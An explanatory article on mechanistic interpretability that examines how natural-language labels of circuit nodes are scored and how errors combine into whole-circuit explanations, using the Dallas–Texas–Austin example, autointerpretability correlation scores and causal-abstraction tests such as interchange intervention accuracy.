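# Scoring natural-language explanations of whole circuits, and how errors in node labels add up

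## Circuits, labels and the explanation built from them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network performs well. Because nobody writes the resulting procedure by hand, researchers have to discover what it is. A common approach is to pick one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right city, and look for the part of the network that produces it, called a circuit. Researchers write a short description, or label, of what each piece of the circuit does, then join the labels into a circuit explanation, which is an account of how the behaviour comes about. Methods for checking circuits are fairly mature, and there are established ways to score single labels, but methods for checking the explanation as a whole are newer and much less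 settled.

Most of these networks are transformer language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between token positions, and an MLP, a block of simple units called neurons, processes the information at each position. The numbers these parts compute on a given input are called activations.

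A node is one unit of a circuit, and researchers have some freedom in choosing the units. Much of the work so far has used whole attention heads or MLP layers. Single neurons are smaller units, but many of them respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) instead used features, which are directions or learned units in the activations that one can treat as single variables. They trained a second network to imitate the MLP layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, and gave it 30 million features, of which only a few hundred are active on a typical token. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that features are often unnecessary, because neurons give equally small circuits if one reads them inside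 the MLP rather than at its output.

For a single prompt, the usual product is an attribution graph. Its nodes include the input tokens, the active features and the likely next tokens, and its weighted edges estimate how much each node contributed to later ones. In the method of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

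$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection on that prompt. The edges arriving at a feature sum to its input, so a researcher can read off which earlier nodes pushed it up and which pushed it down.

Even after pruning, one of these graphs often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers therefore group features that seem to play the same role into a supernode, which they treat as one node. For example, in a prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D mattered for the acronym, so they grouped the three into one supernode. Researchers judge by hand which features to group, and the team concedes that this is laborious and probably loses information.

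The graph describes the imitation network rather than the model itself. It also holds attention fixed, so it leaves out why the model attended to one word and not another. Lindsey and colleagues treat their graphs as sources of hypotheses and report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". A person would reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. A model might do the same, or it might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in its training data.

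In the attribution graph, the "Dallas" supernode promotes a "Texas" supernode. The "capital" supernode promotes one labelled "say a capital", meaning that its features raise the probability of capital cities as the next word. "Texas" and "say a capital" both feed "say Austin". Joined into one sentence, the labels give the explanation: the model recalls that Dallas is in Texas, and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. ("Recalls" is shorthand for a node becoming active.)

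Arora and colleagues then used neurons to look for the same circuit in a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their automatic tracing returned 257 neurons. They picked 23 of these by hand for their particularly meaningful descriptions, and the 23 fell into six groups that match the categories from the Claude study.

| Label | Neurons in the group | Role in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | stands for the city in the question |
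| state | 6 | marks that the question concerns a state |
| Texas | 2 | holds the intermediate answer |
| capital | 6 | marks that the question concerns a capital |
| say a capital | 4 | raises the probability of capital cities |
| say Austin | 3 | raises the probability of "Austin" |

The agreement across two models is striking, though the hand-picking contributed to it. The labels are reasonable summaries for this prompt, but not general definitions of the neurons. Of the two "Dallas" neurons, one responds primarily to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. One of the "say Austin" neurons has to do with words ending in "un".

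Researchers test whether the real model works as the graph suggests by changing the model's activations and observing the effects downstream. Three kinds of these interventions are common.

Ablation removes a node's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on another input. If the "Texas" node contributes to the output "Austin", ablating it should make that output less likely.

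An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, runs the model on one input but sets a node's activation to the value it had on another. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of copying activations from "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" and checking whether the output changes from "Paris" to "Rome". This finds the nodes that carry the difference between the two prompts, but not those that carry what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

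Steering multiplies a node's activation by a chosen factor or adds to it. A factor of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 ablates the node, and a negative factor reverses the activation's sign.

Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each supernode with negative steering. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", while suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and had little effect on "Texas". We would expect this if two separate paths met at the end. The researchers also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and collected the features that represented California. When they activated those features in the Dallas run and suppressed the Texas ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

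### Right parts, right labels, right account

An explanation of a circuit can be wrong because the circuit contains the wrong parts, because a label doesn't fit its node, or because the parts don't work together as the explanation describes. People often fail to distinguish these errors. The review by Sharkey and colleagues divides reverse engineering into decomposition, description and validation, and puts the role of each component and the interactions between components in the same step. Ameisen and colleagues, however, list interactions as a separate step.

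The standard measure for the parts is circuit faithfulness, which is how well the retained parts reproduce the behaviour on their own. Arora and colleagues define it as

$$F(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,m(C,x) - m(\varnothing,x)\,]}{\mathbb{E}[\,m(M,x) - m(\varnothing,x)\,]}$$

Here $m$ measures the behaviour on an input $x$, for example as the model's raw score for "Austin" minus its score for "Sacramento". $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit set to its average, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node set to its average. In an invented example, the difference in scores is 8 for $M$, 0 for $\varnothing$ and 7.6 for $C$, so faithfulness is 0.95. A companion measure, completeness, uses the same formula but with the circuit ablated and the rest of the model kept, so a good circuit scores near 0.

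The formula doesn't include labels, so renaming the "Texas" node "Bolivia" would not change faithfulness. The whole network, taken as its own circuit, gets perfect scores of 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, however it is explained. Only the requirement that a circuit be small rules it out.

An explanation can be false even when the circuit is faithful and every label is correct. For example, two small models could each have four nodes, labelled "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". In model A, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "say Austin". In model B, "Dallas" also activates "Texas", but "say Austin" gets its input directly from "Dallas" and "capital", as a memorised pairing. Ablating everything except the four nodes leaves both models answering "Austin" exactly as before, so faithfulness is 1 in both. The labels are also correct in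 both, since each node is active on exactly the inputs its label implies. But the explanation that the model first gets "Texas" from "Dallas" and then uses "Texas" to reach "Austin" is true only of model A.

A check for superfluous nodes would remove the "Texas" node in B, because it has no effect on the answer. But if the node gave a small boost to every Texan city, it would pass the check, since ablating it would narrow the gap between "Austin" and "Sacramento". The explanation would still be false, because B never looks up the capital of Texas. Intervening on the disputed step distinguishes the two models. If "Texas" is replaced with "California", A answers "Sacramento", while B still answers "Austin" or shifts towards Californian cities in general.

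Claude 3.5 Haiku passed that test, so it is not simply a case of B. It may not be purely A either, because Lindsey and colleagues report that two-step reasoning coexists with "shortcut" reasoning on this prompt. The sentence "the model recalls Texas and then Austin" is therefore a fair description of only one route, and is misleading about the whole. The swap also doesn't show how much each route contributes in an ordinary run, because the researchers injected the foreign features as strongly as needed to change the answer, and more strongly for places that are not US states.

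In real studies too, a feature can belong in a circuit but have the wrong label, which makes the explanation wrong. For the addition problem 36+59, Ameisen and colleagues found a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. They first thought it represented sums ending in 5, because of the text that followed it in their examples. The feature did belong in the circuit, but the mistaken label would have placed the last digit of the answer one step before the model computes it.

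On another prompt, the same team traced a model through two different imitation networks. In the first network's graph, "Copenhagen" features activated a "Denmark" feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other from layer to layer. The second network folded the Copenhagen features into the first layer, and its graph did not show this reinforcement. Both graphs have sensible labels for the same two concepts but show different interactions between them.

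Arora and colleagues steered each of the six neuron groups in Llama, and only the "state" group left the model's top answer unchanged. Its neurons had high enough attribution scores to enter the circuit, and their descriptions do concern states, but it is unclear whether the group does anything the explanation needs.

Ameisen and colleagues use "mechanistic faithfulness" in yet another sense, to mean whether the imitation network responds to interventions as the original does. One layer after an intervention, the two networks agreed reasonably well (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies compounded over later layers. The team deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour its simplified diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but dull. This is awkward because the written explanation describes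 the simplified diagram.

### Why the account has become the pressing problem

Researchers now largely use software to find a circuit's parts. Sharkey and colleagues describe a series of tools, beginning with ACDC, that identify the subgraph relevant to a task, and they note that these tools do not describe what the parts do. Arora and colleagues used an attribution method that takes a single backward pass through the network. On a standard test of subject–verb agreement, they needed only about 200 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness.

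Describing circuits was slow, manual work, which limited how much could be described, but automation is starting to remove that limit. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline that traces the circuit, groups the neurons and has language models write and score a label for each group. On a set of questions about state capitals, including the Dallas one, it produced 64 labelled supernodes without human involvement. Ablating the one labelled "capital city first token" changed the top answer from "Austin" to "Texas". Ablating the one labelled "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%, and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%.

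Those effects are sensible and support the labels, but they provide little evidence about the two-step account. If "Dallas Texas" is an accurate label, the supernode covers both ends of the first step, so ablating it cannot show whether one end drives the other. More generally, removing one supernode and looking only at the final answer cannot show whether "Texas" is an intermediate step between "Dallas" and "Austin" or is only active alongside them.

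Other automated work has the same gap. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* (2026) uses a simpler pipeline in which a language model reads the feature descriptions and sorts them into supernodes. On a two-step capitals task, it recovered a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. That is a good result for grouping and naming, but a "Texas" supernode would appear in model B as well. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2026) reports that existing automated methods often don't causally test their feature labels, and that the circuit for a short prompt can have thousands of nodes. A researcher checking such an explanation by hand would have to design an experiment for every step, and even one experiment takes much longer than a language model needs to write another explanation.

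## What a single label claims and how often it is wrong

Someone who labels a node "Texas" could be making any of three claims. The first, about the node's inputs, is that it is active on all text about Texas and on no other text. The second, about mediation, is that the node carries the concept of Texas to later nodes, so giving it the value it has for California would make the model continue as if the prompt had been about California. The third, about the node's outputs, is that it makes certain next words more likely, such as "Austin". A one-word label rarely shows which claim its author meant, and a node can satisfy one claim and fail another.

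Arora and colleagues traced a state-capitals circuit with ADAG, their automatic labelling pipeline. According to the pipeline's descriptions, one supernode responds to the word "Answer" in the prompt and promotes the full names of states, such as Oklahoma and Vermont. The label "state names" would be true of its outputs but false of its inputs. A researcher who checked the label by looking for activity on the word "Oklahoma" would reject it, while one who looked at the scores of possible next words would keep it.

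### Predicting activations from a label

The usual way of scoring a label tests only its claim about inputs. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced this method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, where they used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. OpenAI's announcement of the work, which has the same title, gives the total as 307,200 neurons.

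The method gives two language models different jobs. The explainer reads passages that show the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a label. The simulator reads the label and another set of passages, this time without the activations, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token. A recent version of the simulator's prompt, in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), asks for numbers between 0 (not active at all) and 10 (very strongly active). The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and the true activations, which *NeuronScope* (2026) writes as

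$$\text{Score}(E,\mathcal{D}) = \mathrm{Corr}\big(\hat{\mathbf{a}}(E;\mathcal{D}),\ \mathbf{a}(\mathcal{D})\big)$$

Here $E$ is the label, $\mathcal{D}$ is held-out text (text the explainer did not see), $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ is the simulator's predictions for that text, and $\mathbf{a}$ is the true activations. The correlation is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the true values, around 0 if the two are unrelated, and negative if the predictions tend to be high where the true values are low. It does not depend on scale, so a simulator that predicts 2 wherever the true value is 8, and 1 wherever it is 4, still scores 1.

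*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), which deals with image models, adds a stricter test in which scale does count. The test replaces the network's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the final output changes. The paper also recommends using different models as explainer and simulator, because a false label can still lead to good predictions if both models misread a concept in the same way. For example, the input description that ADAG's pipeline chose for one supernode gives "Wichita" and "Fargo", which are cities, as examples of state names. A simulator that looks for those words may still predict well.

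OpenAI found that the scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its labels to account for them. GPT-4's labels were still worse than those people wrote.

### Testing the best labels of 2023

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) checked some of the highest-scoring labels. The researchers randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8.

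The observational mode treats a label as the strict claim that the neuron's activation is above zero if and only if the input fits the label. The researchers built two sets of test sentences for each neuron. For one set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and wrote a sentence around each. For the other, the researchers searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether that text fit the label. They checked the results by hand and removed faulty or ambiguous sentences.

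On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the test inputs that fitted its label (the precision), and 50% of the inputs it fired on fitted the label (the recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56. When the researchers paired labels with random neurons, the F1 score was zero. GPT-4's labels therefore do contain information about their neurons, but they are far from describing all and only the inputs that make a neuron fire.

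A neuron labeled "days of the week" also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on", and did not fire on days of the week that didn't follow "on". Another neuron had a label about small or minor changes but responded similarly to "major" and "enormous". Most activations outside the label had no clear connection with it, but they often formed a coherent concept of their own. This suggests that the neuron responded to several concepts and the label covered only one.

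How could labels like these score 0.8 or more? The original score used only ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but the score can only reveal this if one of the random passages contains "2001". If a fraction $p$ of the passages in the corpus contain it, the chance of this is

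$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

With $p = 0.001$, the chance is about 0.5%, so the label would nearly always get away with it.

Within the sample, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score. All 300 labels had original scores between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation, but there was no sign that a label with 0.95 was more reliable than one with 0.8. The test is harsh in that it counts any activation above zero as firing, so a faint stray activation counts as much as a strong one, whereas the simulator's score depends mostly on strong activations.

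The intervention mode tests whether a neuron mediates the concept in its label. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, giving it the value it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues wrote tasks of this kind for numbers, verbs, locations, people's names, time expressions and plurals, which together cover 27% of GPT-4's labels. They ran 256 pairs of prompts for each task. Since changing one neuron may not be enough to change an answer, they swapped the values of groups of neurons with similar labels, starting with the highest-scoring neurons.

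On most tasks, swapping the neurons that GPT-4's labels pointed to changed the answer about as often as swapping random neurons. Number labels did better than random, but still far worse than the simple method of measuring directly which neurons fired on the relevant words and swapping those. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that did best on this measure accounted for 80% of the causal effect, so some neurons did carry the concepts, but the labels failed to pick them out. The researchers found no task on which swapping a single neuron was enough.

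These figures come from the first version of the method and from single neurons in an old model, so they are not the error rate of current labels.

### Separate scores for inputs and outputs

ADAG gives each supernode two descriptions, one of what it responds to and one of what it promotes, and scores them separately. Arora and colleagues often saw neurons that responded to the same words but pushed the output in opposite directions, which a description of the inputs alone would hide. Nearby text can also be a poor guide to a neuron's role. When they sampled 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. The first-layer neuron that contributed most to the next word was at an earlier position in the text more than half the time.

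The pipeline therefore traces influence in both directions. For a neuron with activation $a$, it computes

$$I_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_i} \qquad\text{and}\qquad O_j = a\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial a}$$

where $x_i$ is the numerical representation of the $i$-th input token and $z_j$ is the model's raw score for a possible next word $j$. $I_i$ estimates how much of the activation came from token $i$, and $O_j$ estimates how much the neuron added to the score of word $j$. ADAG averages each quantity over the neurons in a supernode.

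It then runs the explainer and the simulator twice. For inputs, the explainer receives prompts with the most influential tokens highlighted, and the simulator predicts each token's influence from the description. For outputs, the explainer receives the supernode's contribution to each candidate next word, on a scale from −10 to 10, and the simulator predicts those numbers. Both scores are Pearson correlations between the predicted and actual values.

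Arora and colleagues tested the descriptions on eight hand-picked supernodes from the Dallas circuit. Six are the groups described earlier, and the other two are "location" and "say a location". A human expert wrote descriptions from the same data the explainer saw, and the same simulator scored both sets.

| Supernode | Inputs, model | Inputs, expert | Outputs, model | Outputs, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
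| Dallas | 0.941 | 0.784 | 0.946 | 0.610 |
| Texas | 0.871 | 0.925 | 0.997 | 0.951 |
| state | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.810 | 0.477 |
| capital | 0.928 | 0.907 | 0.828 | 0.792 |
| location | 0.771 | 0.618 | 0.739 | 0.579 |
| say a capital | 0.797 | 0.853 | 0.727 | 0.518 |
| say a location | 0.465 | 0.545 | 0.846 | 0.656 |
| say Austin | 0.437 | 0.665 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| **Mean** | 0.774 | 0.779 | 0.812 | 0.648 |

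In the "state" row, the expert did very well on what the neurons respond to (0.933) and poorly on what they promote (0.477). The model scored 0.810 on the outputs, so a better description of them was available. Scoring only the inputs would have suggested that the expert understood this supernode.

"Say Austin" was the model's weakest supernode on both inputs (0.437) and outputs (0.598). The low input score is perhaps unsurprising, since these neurons are united by the word they promote and may respond to a mixture of things. The low output score is a bigger problem, because promoting "Austin" is all this node is supposed to do in the explanation.

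On average, the model matched the expert on inputs and was clearly better on outputs, but the comparison favours the model. Each of its scores is the highest of 20 attempts, and Arora and colleagues report that going from 5 attempts to 20 raised the input scores substantially. For outputs, they also used Claude Haiku 4.5 as both explainer and simulator, which *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* advises against.

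The short label in the graph has no score. Another language model writes it by condensing the two descriptions into a few words, and the correlations apply only to those descriptions. In the paper's appendix, cluster 8 has the label "not[factual city answers]" in one table and "not[Phoenix Arizona]" in another ("not" marks a supernode that suppresses something). According to the longer description, the cluster suppresses the names of states, capitals and cities in general, so the second label is much too narrow. Neither score tests mediation, because both rely on estimates from ordinary runs of the model.

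### Why labels get low scores

A low score does not always mean that the label is bad. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to describe features of its own activations. GPT-4.1-mini scored each description by comparing it with a reference label from Neuronpedia, a public database of features whose labels also come from a language model. The researchers then checked 100 descriptions that scored 0 by hand to find out what had gone wrong.

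In 43.5% of these cases, the reference label was vague or wrong. For example, one feature was active on phrases like "rather than". Its reference label was about technical terms in computing, while the trained model correctly described it as marking comparisons and contrasts. In another 18%, the feature was active too rarely to provide enough examples for a description, and in 11% the judge had rejected a good description. Only about 27% were mistakes by the trained model.

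The 43.5% figure doesn't apply to Neuronpedia's labels as a whole, because the sample contains only cases of total disagreement, where one would expect to find bad reference labels. The sample also leaves out every case in which the reference and the new description were wrong in the same way, because the judge would have given those a high score. In addition, the team was sorting its own model's failures and could have judged them generously. Still, a separate check with a simulator supports the general point. The reference labels had an average correlation of only 0.433 with the true activations, slightly below the trained model's 0.451.

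The judge agreed fairly well with a person. When both compared the same 100 pairs of descriptions, they made the same choice on 64 pairs and opposite choices on 3. On the other 33, one saw a tie and the other had a preference.

Different scores can also disagree about the same label. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, take this from earlier work and do not measure how often it happens, but they do explain what a disagreement can mean. They use three scores, each running from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for random guessing:

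- **Detection:** a language model reads the label and decides which passages activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing:** the model decides whether someone has marked the right tokens within a passage.
- **Embedding:** a program compares the label with each passage for similarity of meaning, and checks whether the activating passages come out as more similar.

A label with high detection and low fuzzing probably captures the topic but misses the specific words that matter.

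Kim and colleagues tested how far such scores can replace human inspection, using 16,384 features from Google's Gemma 2 9B. Some of these features were "noisy": they were active on passages with nothing in common, so no label could be right. A rule based only on scores classified 58% of the noisy features as well-explained and 10% as noisy. Three experts, working separately with the DECODE software, recognised between 67% and 87% of the noisy features.

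The rule was lenient, however, because it accepted features with an average score above 0.35, which is worse than guessing. The right answers came from a set of 233 features that one of the authors labelled with a language model's help, so they are not an independent ground truth. Two of the three experts largely ignored the scores, and the third consulted them but never changed a decision because of them.

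One of the experts also found a fault that checking each label separately would not reveal. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Each label looked accurate alongside its own examples, but someone relying on the first label would expect that feature to respond to "state".

### Why a score of 0.8 is not an 80% chance

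A true label can have a low score and a false label a high one, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean there is an 80% chance that the label is right. In an invented example with ten tokens, four are mentions of Texas. Node A is active on exactly those four, with activations of 1, 1, 2 and 8. Its label is "Texas", and the simulator predicts 10 for each mention and 0 for everything else. The label is completely right about when the node is active, but the correlation between predicted and actual activations is only 0.62, because the simulator predicts the same value for all four mentions and one of them produces a much stronger response than the others.

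Node B has an activation of 8 on each of the four mentions and never responds to any other state, so its label, "southern states", is wrong. But the other six tokens don't include a southern state, so the simulator makes the same predictions as before, and the correlation is 1.

The scales are different too. A useless label has a correlation of about 0, not 50%, and the correlation can be negative. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in activations that the predictions can account for, which is 64% for a score of 0.8, but that isn't the probability of being right either. The score also depends on the text and the simulator, so it can change when the label and the node stay the same. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* is subtitled "Pipeline Choices Dominate Autointerpretability Score Variance".

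To turn scores into probabilities, researchers would need a large set of labels that they had already found to be right or wrong by some other method. They could then count how many of the labels with scores near 0.8 were right:

$$P(\text{right}\mid \text{score}\approx 0.8) \approx \frac{\text{right labels with scores near } 0.8}{\text{all labels with scores near } 0.8}$$

The answer would hold only for similar nodes, text and simulators. Huang and colleagues came close to this with their 300 high-scoring labels, but they report averages, which don't show how the errors are spread across labels. A mean precision of 0.64 could mean that 64% of the labels had perfect precision and the rest had zero, or that every label was right about 64% of the text it covered and none was fully correct.

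Researchers would also have to decide what makes a label right. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues point out that "mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover all Italian food or just the ingredients of a pizza. Even a precise label could be right about which inputs activate a node and wrong about what the node mediates, so each claim needs its own probability. In the Dallas circuit, the product of the model's input scores for "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin" is 0.36, which is not the probability that all three labels are right.

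## Turning a written explanation into a causal model that can be tested

An explanation's claims about how nodes affect one another need a separate test. Researchers can design one by rewriting the explanation as a small program called a causal model. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define it as a set of variables, the values each can take, and a rule that computes each variable from the others. Intervening on a variable means replacing its rule with a fixed value while leaving the other rules unchanged.

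### From the Dallas sentence to a prediction

The explanation was that the model recalls that Dallas is in Texas, and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. It mentions a city, a state and a capital, so the causal model needs the variables City, State and Capital. Its rules are two look-up tables:

$$\text{State}=\text{stateOf}(\text{City}),\qquad \text{Capital}=\text{capitalOf}(\text{State})$$

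The sentence covers only Dallas, but the tables also need entries for other cities so that an experiment has something to change. For Oakland, they give California and then Sacramento. The word "capital" isn't a variable here because it is the same in every prompt. To test what the "capital" supernode does, a researcher would have to add a variable for the question and include prompts that ask for something else about the state.

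The next step is to write an alignment map, which matches each variable to a part of the network. City corresponds to the city's name in the prompt, and Capital to the model's next word. State is harder to place because the "Texas" supernode in the explanation represents only one value of the variable, and on an Oakland prompt other features represent California. State therefore corresponds to a family of features, and its value depends on which of them are active. This is why Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features as well as activating the California ones. The map could instead assign State to all the activations at one layer and token position, which a researcher can copy between runs without knowing what each feature means.

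The researcher also has to choose the prompts. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* has a list of 100 suitable ones, each with its intermediate step and answer. But half are about countries (Toronto, Canada, Ottawa), and one is about the state containing the Grand Canyon, which isn't a city. Using the whole list would turn the Dallas sentence into a much broader claim, in which one variable holds both states and countries. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) also leave out any pair of prompts if the model gets either answer wrong before any intervention. This makes sense, because if the model can't name the capital of Alaska, there is no successful lookup to test, but it limits the conclusion to prompts the model answers correctly.

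The causal model now makes predictions, but so does the memorised pairing of Dallas with Austin, which fits the same sentence if "and then" means only that Texas becomes active first. Under this rival the rule for State is unchanged, but the rule for Capital is

$$\text{Capital}=\text{memorised}(\text{City})$$

With both sets of rules written out, a researcher can work out what the chain model and the memory model predict for an interchange intervention on State with any pair of prompts:

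| Prompt being run | State copied from | Chain model predicts | Memory model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Oakland | Sacramento | Austin |
| Dallas | Birmingham | Montgomery | Austin |
| Oakland | Dallas | Austin | Sacramento |
| Dallas | Houston | Austin | Austin |

Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer of "Sacramento" fits the chain model in the first row. Copying the state from a Houston prompt would have revealed nothing, because Houston is also in Texas.

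### What the sentence leaves open

The sentence doesn't specify where in the network State is, and the result can depend heavily on where a researcher looks. Mueller and colleagues tested the hypothesis that a model answering a multiple-choice question first works out the position of the right answer and then retrieves its letter. In Gemma 2 2B, copying all the activations at one place matched the predictions for the position variable on 77% of pairs at the best layer, but on only 44% when averaged over layers. A researcher who tested only a layer with an average score would have rejected an explanation that does quite well at another layer.

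It also doesn't specify whether the route through Texas is the only one, or how strong it is. If both routes exist, as they seem to in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model's score for a word $k$ could be

$$z_k=\alpha\,[k=\text{capitalOf}(\text{State})]+\beta\,[k=\text{memorised}(\text{City})]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. In an ordinary run, "Austin" gets $\alpha+\beta$. With California swapped in, "Sacramento" gets $\alpha$ and "Austin" gets $\beta$, so the answer changes whenever $\alpha$ is larger. If $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=3$, the answer changes, even though memory supplied three eighths of the original score. If $\alpha=3$ and $\beta=5$, the answer stays "Austin", even though the chain exists. Doubling the strength of the injected California signal in the second case gives "Sacramento" a score of 6 against 5, and the answer changes after all. The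 stronger swap therefore hides which route matters more.

A large experiment on the same question shows how much these choices matter. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) tested Gemma 2 2B on all 2,450 ordered pairs of US states. For each pair, they suppressed the features belonging to one state's prompt and amplified those belonging to the other's. The model switched to the intended capital on 72.8% of pairs, compared with 0.7% when they intervened on random features matched in number and layer. This is strong evidence that the pipeline grouped the right features.

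This result is weaker evidence for the two-step account because Birardi and Paulo tried the city, state and capital features separately and in every combination, then counted the best result for each pair. If the default strength failed, they searched for one that worked. A pair could therefore count as a success because amplifying the "Sacramento" features made the model output "Sacramento", which would also happen under the memory model. Testing the chain would require the results for the state features alone, at a strength chosen beforehand. The method also rarely worked when the target was Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont or Alaska, so an explanation based on Dallas may not hold for every state. Birardi and Paulo attribute these failures to the low probability the model gave those capitals to begin with.

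If a researcher settles these questions only after seeing the results, the explanation can't fail. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, illustrate this with a dialogue. Sofia is sure that A causes B and tells Omar what he will observe if he intervenes on B. Twice he observes something else, and each time she replies that he hasn't performed the intervention she meant. When his result matches her prediction, she takes it as proof. Jørgensen and colleagues show that under her way of interpreting interventions, every causal model that fits the observational data passes.

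Someone defending the Dallas explanation could also explain away a failed swap. If the answer stayed "Austin", they could say the swap missed part of State, and if the model produced nonsense, they could say the swap disturbed something else. Either excuse might be true, but the researcher should still fix the swap's location, strength and expected answer in advance, and treat a revised alignment map as a new hypothesis that needs testing on new prompts.

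### Causal abstraction and interchange intervention accuracy

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gave this kind of test a general form. Its introductory example is a network that adds three numbers, with the hypothesis that it first computes $S=x+y$ and then adds $z$. On the input (1, 2, 3), the causal model outputs 6. If $S$ is set to 9, its value on (4, 5, 6), the causal model outputs 9 + 3 = 12. To test the hypothesis, the researcher copies the activations at the place assigned to $S$ from the network's run on (4, 5, 6) into its run on (1, 2, 3), and checks whether the network also outputs 12.

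Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the causal model, $\mathcal{N}$ the network, $X$ a variable and $\Pi_X$ the part of the network that the alignment map assigns to it. The base input $b$ is the one being run, and the source input $c$ is the one that supplies the value. The test is whether

$$\mathcal{H}_{X\leftarrow c}(b)=\mathcal{N}_{\Pi_X\leftarrow c}(b)$$

The left side is the causal model's output on $b$ when $X$ is set to its value on $c$. The right side is the network's output on $b$ when $\Pi_X$ is set to its activations on $c$. The causal model is a causal abstraction of the network if the two sides agree for every pair of inputs and every intermediate variable, including swaps of several variables at once.

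The network can be far more complicated than the causal model and still satisfy this definition. In the addition example, the activations assigned to $S$ might also vary with $z$, so a probe (a small model trained to read a value off the activations) could find $z$ there. But if the equation holds for all pairs, that information about $z$ doesn't affect the output, so the explanation can leave it out.

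Geiger and colleagues also applied the method to language, using models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They hypothesized that the models follow a tree, comparing matching phrases and combining the results. They tested the tree one phrase at a time, using a smaller causal model with that phrase's comparison as its only intermediate step. A BERT-based network that got 88% of the test questions right partly followed the tree, while a simpler network that got 46% right showed no sign of it.

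A large network will rarely match on every pair, so researchers report the proportion of pairs on which it does. This is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

$$\text{IIA}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(b,c)\in\mathcal{D}}\mathbb{1}\big[\mathcal{H}_{X\leftarrow c}(b)=\mathcal{N}_{\Pi_X\leftarrow c}(b)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of pairs, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. One of the causal models in Mueller and colleagues adds two-digit numbers by carrying a one. For 17 + 25 the carry is 1, and for 30 + 47 it is 0. If the carry from the second sum replaces the carry in the first, the answer should fall from 42 to 32. They found no convincing carry variable with any of their methods. The best IIA was 65% in Llama 3.1 8B and 44% in Gemma 2 2B, where Mueller and colleagues judge the results no better than chance. The models may not carry ones at all, or they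 may store the carry in a form that these methods can't isolate.

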